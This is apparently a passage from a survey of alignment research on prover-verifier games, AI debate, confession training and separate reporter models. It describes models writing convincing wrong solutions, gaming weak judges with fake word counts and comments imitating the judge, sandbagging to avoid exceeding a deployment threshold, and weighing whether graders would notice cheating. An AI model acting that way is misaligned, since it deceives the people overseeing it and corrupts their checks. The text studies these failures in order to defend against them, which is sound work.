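The outcome of the game depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose that half the pictures contain a plus sign and the verifier can't find it without help. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its messages. The prover's penalty is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages are informative, the penalty falls to 0 on pictures with a plus sign, but on the others $q$ falls towards 0 and the penalty grows without limit. The prover does best by sending meaningless messages, which keep $q$ at 0.5 and the penalty at about 0.69 on every picture.

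Suppose the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the picture, and the prover adapts to that rule. A verifier that accepted claims without evidence would do badly, because the prover would claim a plus sign every time. The verifier does best with a rule that only a real plus sign can satisfy, and the prover then does best by pointing to one whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly those in which the verifier can rely on the prover's evidence. If both choose their strategies at the same time, before either sees the picture, such an outcome is still stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

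### Completeness, soundness and the two rewards

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. They wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a judge could easily follow them and spot any errors.

Let $x$ be a problem and $z$ a proposed solution. The verifier gives the solution a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1, and $g(x,z)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it and its verifier have two properties:

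- *Completeness*: on every problem, the prover's solution is right and the verifier accepts it, so $g = v = 1$.
- *Soundness*: if any prover from the same family of models writes a wrong solution, the verifier rejects it, so $g = 0$ implies $v = 0$.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. In the bug-fixing example, completeness requires an approval rate for good work, $a$, of 1, and soundness requires a false positive rate, $f$, of 0, even when a model is trying to raise it. Real networks achieve neither perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how close theirs came.

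They trained one prover to play two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, $h$, it should write right solutions that the verifier accepts. As the sneaky prover, $s$, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier's reward is

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,g(x,h(x))\big) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,g(x,s(x))\big),$$

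where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over problems and $\ell$ is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. The prover's reward is

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,g(x,h(x))\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-g(x,s(x))\big).$$

The second input to $r$ is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role, which means it is correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one. Any solution that suits the role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, however convincing the unsuitable one is. Among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one must earn more.

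Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and the prover responds as well as it can, their strategies are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Roughly, if the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would submit it, so the verifier would do better with a stricter rule.

The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. A real model can implement only some of these functions, and training may not find the best of them. A verifier could therefore reject the wrong solutions from every sneaky prover its developers train and still accept wrong solutions that those provers never found.

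### One round of training

The experiment used GSM8K, the word problems from Uesato and colleagues' study, plus 100,000 similar problems written by ChatGPT. In the main runs, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover in its original training. A round goes as follows:

1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right one higher. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
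2. The prover practises on other problems with RL, taking the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
3. Training stops once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training material. Both networks then start again from their original state, so only the material changes between rounds.

The reward that worked best differs from the one in the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues subtracted the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem from each solution's score, then rewarded only solutions that scored above average. The table shows the rewards for a solution that scores 0.5 above the average and for one that scores below it.

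| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 0.5 above average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

So a helpful prover loses more for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing than for this convincing wrong one, which the theorem's conditions don't allow. But when Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that always put the role first, sneaky provers didn't consistently need longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

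### The cost of being easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues measured how legible solutions were to people by giving contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They began with a model trained only to get the right final answer. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

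The game avoided this. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and correct much more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax.

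Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. The reward may also have raised the measured tax, since it penalised correct solutions that a much smaller network couldn't follow. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) use one model to work out the answer and a second to explain it.

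The prover earned no reward for being clear to people, so Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to the small verifier carried over to the contractors. This effect depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, illegible provers. When the two had equal compute, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. The prover may have needed a verifier that could follow the mathematics but not fill in gaps, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused these results.

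### A skilled deceiver as a by-product

The sneaky prover also improved. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones had subtler flaws, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. By GPT-4's grading of small portions of these solutions, the average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst portion stayed bad, so the prover had learned to put a flaw in an otherwise sound solution. The contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as having design flaws.

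The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, so a developer who releases the helpful one also releases a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that find errors. They also trained separate sneaky provers to attack finished verifiers, so the two roles don't have to share a network.

Those attacks give some idea of how sound the verifiers had become. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack, for as long as 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round.

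The game also needs problems with known answers. Without them, a developer can't label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier's training, or check whether the prover did what its role required. This is a serious restriction, since people most need help judging work when nobody has the answer. A developer could train on problems with known answers and hope that the model's solutions stay legible on other problems, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

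### Putting the opponent in front of the judge

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, training against an adversary makes the verifier harder to fool, but no adversary challenges the solutions the verifier scores later. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, so the judge can hear objections to each answer before deciding. Training can reward whichever side the judge picks, so it needs no answer key.

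*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such arguments help judges. It used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only those.

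For comparison, a single model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it, a setup researchers call consultancy. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| How the judge got help | Accuracy, model judges | Accuracy, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These accuracies also indicate how much a model would gain by arguing for the right answer. In consultancy, the judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, so its accuracy is

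$$A = \tfrac12\,a + \tfrac12\,(1-f), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a - f = 2A - 1.$$

In the bug-fixing example, $a - f$ was how much more finished work earned than a bluff. For a debater, the corresponding gap is the chance of winning with the right answer minus the chance of winning with the wrong one, $A - (1-A) = 2A - 1$. With model judges, the gap is 0.08 in consultancy and 0.52 in debate; with human judges, it is 0.56 and 0.76. Khan and colleagues assigned the sides, so these gaps are the incentive a model would have faced if it could choose its side, but the study did not observe models making that choice.

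### What persuasion earns when someone can answer back

To make the models more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had them write as many as 16 versions of an argument, then used another model that hadn't read the story to pick the most persuasive one. Greater persuasiveness made judges' verdicts more accurate when the models were debaters, but less accurate when they were consultants.

The difference is easiest to see in the ratings that Khan and colleagues gave the debaters, which work like chess ratings. A model has one rating for arguing right answers, $E^C$, and another for arguing wrong ones, $E^I$. When it debates a copy of itself, the judge picks the right answer with probability

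$$A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}.$$

If a livelier style adds 100 points to both debaters' ratings, the difference between them and the judge's accuracy stay the same. A 100-point advantage for the debater with the right answer gives 64% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. Extra persuasiveness therefore helps the judge only if it helps the truthful side more, as it did here. The debater with the right answer could quote a line that contradicted its opponent, which the opponent then had to explain away.

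A consultant has no opponent to cancel the effect of style. As the consultant becomes more persuasive, $a$ and $f$ can both rise, and if both reach 1, the judge's accuracy is 50%. Wen and colleagues' training made their models persuasive in this way, without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in earlier consultancy experiments with people to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

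Khan and colleagues' comparison may be unfair to consultancy. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the study's model judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. Given the judge's 54% accuracy, that would mean it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones, so almost any second opinion would help it.

A follow-up by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and trained a model to debate rather than just picking the best of the model's arguments. Michael reports that debate was still the only method in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate. But this judge couldn't read the stories either, so both experiments may mainly show that an opponent is good at bringing out evidence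 the judge can't see.

### Judges with the whole solution in front of them

A judge may see all the evidence and still be unable to assess it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for something it considered false.

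The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points without making it reject many more right answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the work much less often once a critic had commented, treating the objection as evidence in itself instead of verifying it. This explanation is provisional because there were only five pairings. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so most of the improvement came from a single critique.

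Results with people have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group had started below chance, though, and would have reached 50% by answering at random the second time. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

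Results with model judges were mixed. One debate experiment raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a similar one lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of similar models discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so discussion among judges can favour the wrong answer even after they have heard both sides.

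Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical tricks moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments measured judges' verdicts on models that weren't being trained to win, so they can't show what a model would learn from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results.

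In the version without a critic, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour, and it kept rising during training while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

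In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which earned $1-r$. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones now held roughly steady, and accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the collapse may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

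Kenton and colleagues also tried making the solutions easier to check by requiring short, numbered steps. With this requirement, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' game, the requirement imposed a layout and did not make the judge harder to fool.

### When the opponent is the problem

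A critic with a reward of $1-r$ gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a right one. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Both $a$ and $f$ must then have been close to 0. A low false positive rate doesn't help if the judge also rejects right solutions, because the model then has little reason to solve the problem properly.

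Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance, but it also gives an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing the critic to be honest was not enough. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, but they hadn't trained their models to win. Replies also added nothing in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

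In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the known answers. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A critic that can recognise a correct solution may therefore still fail to convince the judge.

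An opponent also needs access to the evidence that would expose an error. In Khan and colleagues' study, both debaters had read the story. If an agent falsely reports that it has read every file, an opponent who sees only the report has nothing to quote to dispute the claim.

A wrong argument can be too complicated for anyone to refute, even with full access. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones and hides the flaw where finding it is harder than answering the original question. In one proposed remedy, the opponent gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The debater then chooses which claim to examine further, and gains if its probability is wrong. An honest opponent therefore only needs to judge realistically how likely each claim is, without having to find the flaw. Guan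 and Hou tried to train language models this way and report that it failed to produce truthful reasoning. But their models had only 1 billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about what larger models could learn.

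## Can doing the work and reporting on it be trained separately?

Kirchner and colleagues' prover received one reward for a text that had to both solve the problem and be easy to check. The agent in the bug-fixing example is in a similar position because its judge gives a single approval for the fix and the closing message together. If a developer increases the reward for admitting failure, the agent has less incentive to attempt the fix.

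Developers can assign the work and the reporting to different models, or give one model a separate reward for each. They can also keep a single reward and set aside part of it for accurate self-assessment.

### A translator that has to keep the answer

Kim and Lee put the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' game at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of answers correct instead of 80%. To avoid this tax, they train one model, the solver, only to get right answers. Then they freeze the solver and train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them.

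The translator plays two roles, like the prover in the original game. In the faithful role, it reads the problem and the solver's working, and should arrive at the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer, so that it can avoid it, and should argue convincingly for a wrong one.

The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. If its reward depended on the answer being right, it would have to solve the problem as well as explain it, like Kirchner and colleagues' prover. If its reward depended only on convincing the verifier, it could replace a right answer with a wrong one that is easier to defend.

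Keeping the solver's wrong answers also makes the verifier's verdict more useful, because when the verifier rejects a clear restatement of an answer, the reader has reason to doubt the answer and not just the explanation. Kim and Lee prove a version of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem in which the translator must keep every solver answer rather than get every answer right. When the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators both argue for wrong answers, and in equilibrium neither convinces the verifier.

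The reward in the experiment is more complicated. The translator writes four restatements of each solution, and the training software measures how many standard deviations each one's verifier score is above or below the group's average. The table shows the faithful translator's reward.

| Restatement | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, below-average score | −2 | −2 |
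| Keeps the answer, 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A very convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore earns less than a mildly convincing one. But a restatement that makes the solver's mistake obvious to the verifier will usually score below average and earn −2. Any above-average defence of a wrong answer earns more than that, because no score in a group of four can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average. The theorem doesn't cover this formula because it assumes a simpler reward that always rises with the verifier's score.

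### Equally accurate, but is it easier to check?

On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A model that Kim and Lee trained with their own version of Kirchner and colleagues' game got 22.3% right.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. This shows that a second model can learn to copy an answer reliably. Kim and Lee did no human study, so we don't know whether people can check the translator's text more easily. They report that its solutions became shorter and more structured. They also found that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to produce convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool.

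One of their examples shows why shorter solutions aren't always easier to check. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator wrote out the sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it worked out 42 and 126, then gave the answer 168 without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator's final version had the same two steps but gave the answer 126. The two solutions differed mainly in the last line, and neither showed the addition a reader would need to see which was right. A reader can easily do that addition here, but might not be able to fill in a missing step in a harder problem.

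The 22.3% may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is. Its prover had to write the finished solution straight away, whereas the translator could draw on the solver's rough working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the legibility tax. Their version of the game lost about 35 points compared with the solver, much more than the 20 lost in Kirchner and colleagues' version. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately before writing for the verifier.

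The models were also old and small. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which started at 9.6% accuracy, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

A bigger limitation for agents' reports is that "faithful" refers only to the final answer. Kim and Lee's prompt tells the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't check whether it does. A reader who wants a valid solution is no worse off if the translator reaches the same answer by different reasoning. But a translator that wrote up an agent's work this way could describe steps the agent never took.

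### A confession that cannot hurt the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) keeps one model and gives it two separately rewarded outputs. The model first answers the user as usual, and a reward model scores that answer for correctness, style, safety and so on. A further message then asks for a confession, which contains:

- a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
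- an analysis of whether it met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

Another reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in.

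This removes the conflict in the bug-fixing example, because the agent can earn the reward for a confession in every run by truthfully reporting whether it fixed the bug or bluffed. A larger reward for honesty therefore doesn't make skipping the work more attractive.

If training added the rewards for the answer and the confession together, an agent might still earn more by misbehaving, because an admission can be easier to prove than a claim to have followed every instruction. OpenAI applies the confession's reward only to the confession, which should prevent this because that reward then doesn't reinforce the decisions that led to the answer.

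OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model misbehaved half the time, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and if it misbehaved a tenth of the time, it failed to confess 44% of them. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since the tasks were meant to produce violations. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

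Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model hadn't misbehaved, the training made little difference, because even without it the model mostly said it hadn't misbehaved or didn't bring it up. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure.

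### Training with a judge that cannot count

OpenAI also tried rewarding both outputs with the same weak judge. One task was to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted the labels. During training, the judge's scores for the answers rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers were getting worse.

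The confessions improved over the same period. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it hadn't just learned to confess every time.

Their explanation is that an honest confession can be easy even when the task is hard. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that properly passes its tests and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward. When the model then writes its confession, it can point to the line of code that cheats, and the judge only has to check that line instead of finding the cheat itself. If the judge would accept a false denial half the time but accepts this admission more often, admitting the cheat earns more reward.

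This is the condition for candour from the bug-fixing example, $c > f$, applied to a different text. A judge that has trouble counting the words in a whole letter may be able to count those in one sentence after reading that the sentence's label is wrong.

The word-count test is good evidence that confessions can stay honest while answers get worse. The fault is obvious to anyone who looks, and the model knew it was guessing, since its reasoning included that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. The test is weaker evidence about faults that would be hard to demonstrate even with the model's help.

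### Is the truth always easier to support?

Models often know when they are cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding tasks in which the tests conflicted with the written specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 454 of 467 episodes of cheating (97%), so it nearly always had something to confess. But in 35% of the episodes, it also considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

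That second finding matters for the main objection to confessions, which a reader raised in the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post. An admission is easy to check, but a statement that nothing is wrong is as hard to check as the original work. A model could therefore learn to report what a person would have concluded from the visible signs. For example, OpenAI's robot hand only appeared to hold an object. A model trained on the judge's conclusions could report that the hand had grasped it, and a judge watching through the same camera would agree.

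Another participant thought this might not matter much, because language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, including honest ones. Training may then only have to strengthen an existing tendency to report truthfully, and occasional errors by the judge would do little harm. Someone replied by distinguishing random errors from consistent ones. If a judge ignores the model's evidence and reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, a truthful model earns the reward 90% of the time, but a model that always states what the judge already believes earns it every time, even though the two models give the same report in most cases.

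This calculation leaves out two things that Barak and colleagues' argument depends on. Evidence in a confession can change the judge's verdict, and a model may be bad at predicting which falsehoods the judge will accept. The reader who raised the objection agreed that confessions can work while models are bad at this, and expected them to help with obvious cheating. The disagreement is mostly about how long confessions will keep working as models get better at predicting their judges, and about tasks where even an honest explanation is hard to verify.

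A model could also write a confession that is accurate but leaves out the worst part. Suppose the judge notices an omission 1% of the time but misunderstands a true explanation of a complicated fault 5% of the time. If the model loses the same reward in either case, it does better to list a few small faults and omit the complicated one. A developer could discourage this by penalizing omissions much more heavily, or by giving the judge more compute than the model.

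One of Barak and colleagues' tests may show a mild form of this. The model read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. On this test, the confessions appeared to get worse with training. In most of the cases that counted as failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it wanted to stay below the threshold. It may have been concealing its motive or may not have known how much the threshold influenced it. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline.

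The format also limits what a confession can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer the form's questions honestly but leave out a problem the form doesn't ask about, even though that problem might appear in its chain of thought. In an early comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the reasoning, though confessions improved some results. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, and a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal that.

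### What happens if a confession has consequences?

Since the reward for the answer ignores the confession, confession training doesn't stop a model from cheating. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour, not to prevent it. A developer who reads thousands of confessions to cheating will want to penalise the cheating.

Suppose a confession earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. An honest admission earns 0.4 more on average than a false denial. If the developer subtracts more than 0.4 from the total reward whenever the model admits a violation, denial becomes the better choice. The penalty in Google's accidental run had a similar effect on the model's reasoning.

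The developer can use a confession without penalising the model for it. If the model confesses that it labelled its sentences with false word counts, the developer can give the judge a program that counts words. False counts then bring less reward in future answers, whether or not the model confesses to them.

Confession training also doesn't require anyone to know the right answer or whether the model misbehaved. Barak and colleagues therefore hope to include it in all of a model's RL training, not only in special safety tests. But they describe the work so far as limited in scale. A judge is also easier to mislead when it has no independent way to tell whether a model misbehaved.

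### One reward for a proof and its self-assessment

Part of the reward for DeepSeek's proof-writing model depends on how it assesses its own proofs. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore asked the model to follow each proof with a self-analysis that scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 using the verifier's marking guide.

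Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ the model's score for itself. The reward is

$$R = F \cdot \big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,M\big).$$

$F$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. $M$ is the quality of the self-analysis, based on whether the faults it lists are real and justify the score it gives. The table shows the total reward when $F$ is 1 and $M$ is at its maximum.

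| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

In SALMON, the assistant could raise its score by praising its own answer, because the reward model treated the praise as part of the answer. DeepSeek's verifier scores the proof separately from the self-analysis, so praise in the self-analysis can't raise the proof's score, $s$. Praising a flawed proof only lowers the second part of the reward. Understating the proof's quality or inventing faults also reduces the reward.

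The weights still give the model a strong reason to write a good proof. A model that makes no attempt and admits it earns 0.24, while a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. If we subtract 0.05 for effort, as in the bug-fixing example, and assume the verifier makes no mistakes, an honest attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds about 7%. The threshold would be 5% if self-assessment earned nothing and a correct proof alone earned the full 1.

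However, the formula rewards the model for agreeing with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong. Suppose the model has found a flaw in its proof, but the verifier will give the proof full marks with probability $f$ and 0 otherwise. Rating itself 1 earns the model $f$ on average, while the honest rating of 0 earns $0.76f + 0.24(1-f)$, which is higher only if $f$ is below one half.

In OpenAI's method, an admission can direct the judge to a fault it would have missed. DeepSeek's verifier, however, scores the proof without reading the admission. If the model points out a fault the verifier overlooked, the score it gives itself no longer matches the verifier's, and it loses reward. A developer could let the verifier read the self-analysis first, but the model might then learn to influence the verdict by praising its own proof.

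The finished model seemed to assess itself well. On difficult competition problems, it wrote 32 separate series of revised proofs and picked the best proof by its own scores. The verifier rated the chosen proofs well above the average. This partly tests whether the model learned to imitate the verifier, but mathematicians also examined some of the final proofs. Shao and colleagues report that when the model hadn't fully solved a problem, it typically identified the genuine faults in its proof.

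Later work has adopted parts of this method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also rewards a proof verifier based on how well the faults it reports match expert annotations. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that mostly copied DeepSeek's rewards but removed the one for self-analysis. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold medal cutoff.

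So a system can write excellent proofs without a reward for self-assessment. This doesn't rule out a benefit from that reward, because Moshkov and colleagues used several models, had separate verifiers judge every proof 16 times, and had trained one of the models on examples that included self-evaluations. Their result also shows how models can share a mistake. During the competition, the system's own verifiers estimated its score at about 32, and a separate panel of models later gave about the same figure. The official score was 30, and the entire difference came from two problems on which the human graders gave one point each. A model rewarded for agreeing with such a verifier would learn to overrate the same proofs.

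### A reporter that is switched off during the work

OpenAI and DeepSeek each use the same network to do the work and to report on it. Barak and colleagues see this as a possible advantage because, when writing a confession, the network can draw on its internal activity, including information it never wrote out. They haven't yet measured how much this helps.

When the same network produces both texts, training on one could also change the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewarding a model for safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe as well, even if the judge never sees the reasoning. A summary of the work, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that combining separate models for reasoning and output with a more narrowly targeted reward helped in two settings but hurt task performance in a third. In OpenAI's weak-judge test,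 though, answers and confessions moved in opposite directions despite the shared network, so spillover doesn't always make the two texts more alike.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep most of the network shared but train reporting in a small add-on, a set of extra weights that changes the network's behaviour only when switched on. The model does its task with the add-on off. The software then switches the add-on on and asks for a review of the answer. Neither the user nor the original model sees this review. Training the add-on can't change how the model behaves when the add-on is off, so a developer could make the reporter very suspicious without making the model worse at its job.

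They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. One quirk was to mention countries' populations in parentheses, even where irrelevant. An outsider reading the answer can't tell that the model learned this to earn reward.

| Who reviewed the answers | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
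| The trained model, without the add-on | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| The original model, without the training in quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the best add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The large gap between the original model and the add-on suggests that the reporter used something the network had learned about the quirks, not just clues in the text. Its written reviews sometimes named the exact quirk, which is encouraging because the network had learned to deny the behaviour and the add-on's training examples contained none of the quirks.

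These results call for caution. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for the review. In the best version, the add-on is also on while the network rereads the answer, so the reporter doesn't receive exactly the internal activity that produced the answer. A version that preserved this activity was 85–87% accurate overall, compared with 96% for the best version.

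False alarms would be a problem in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is rarer than in this test. If 1% of 10,000 answers were bad, a reporter with these error rates would catch about 97 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 465 good ones. A detailed admission isn't proof either. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model that had learned from a harmless model "confessed" to a specific, sinister-sounding goal that nobody had given it, with details that largely followed from the question.

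### What the separation protects

| Design | Who does the work, and for what reward | Who reports, and for what reward | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator (Kim and Lee) | A solver, for right answers | A second model, for keeping the answer and convincing a verifier | The explanation omits or invents steps |
| Confession (OpenAI) | One model, for the usual mix of qualities | The same model, for honesty alone | The model omits faults the judge wouldn't find, or its motive |
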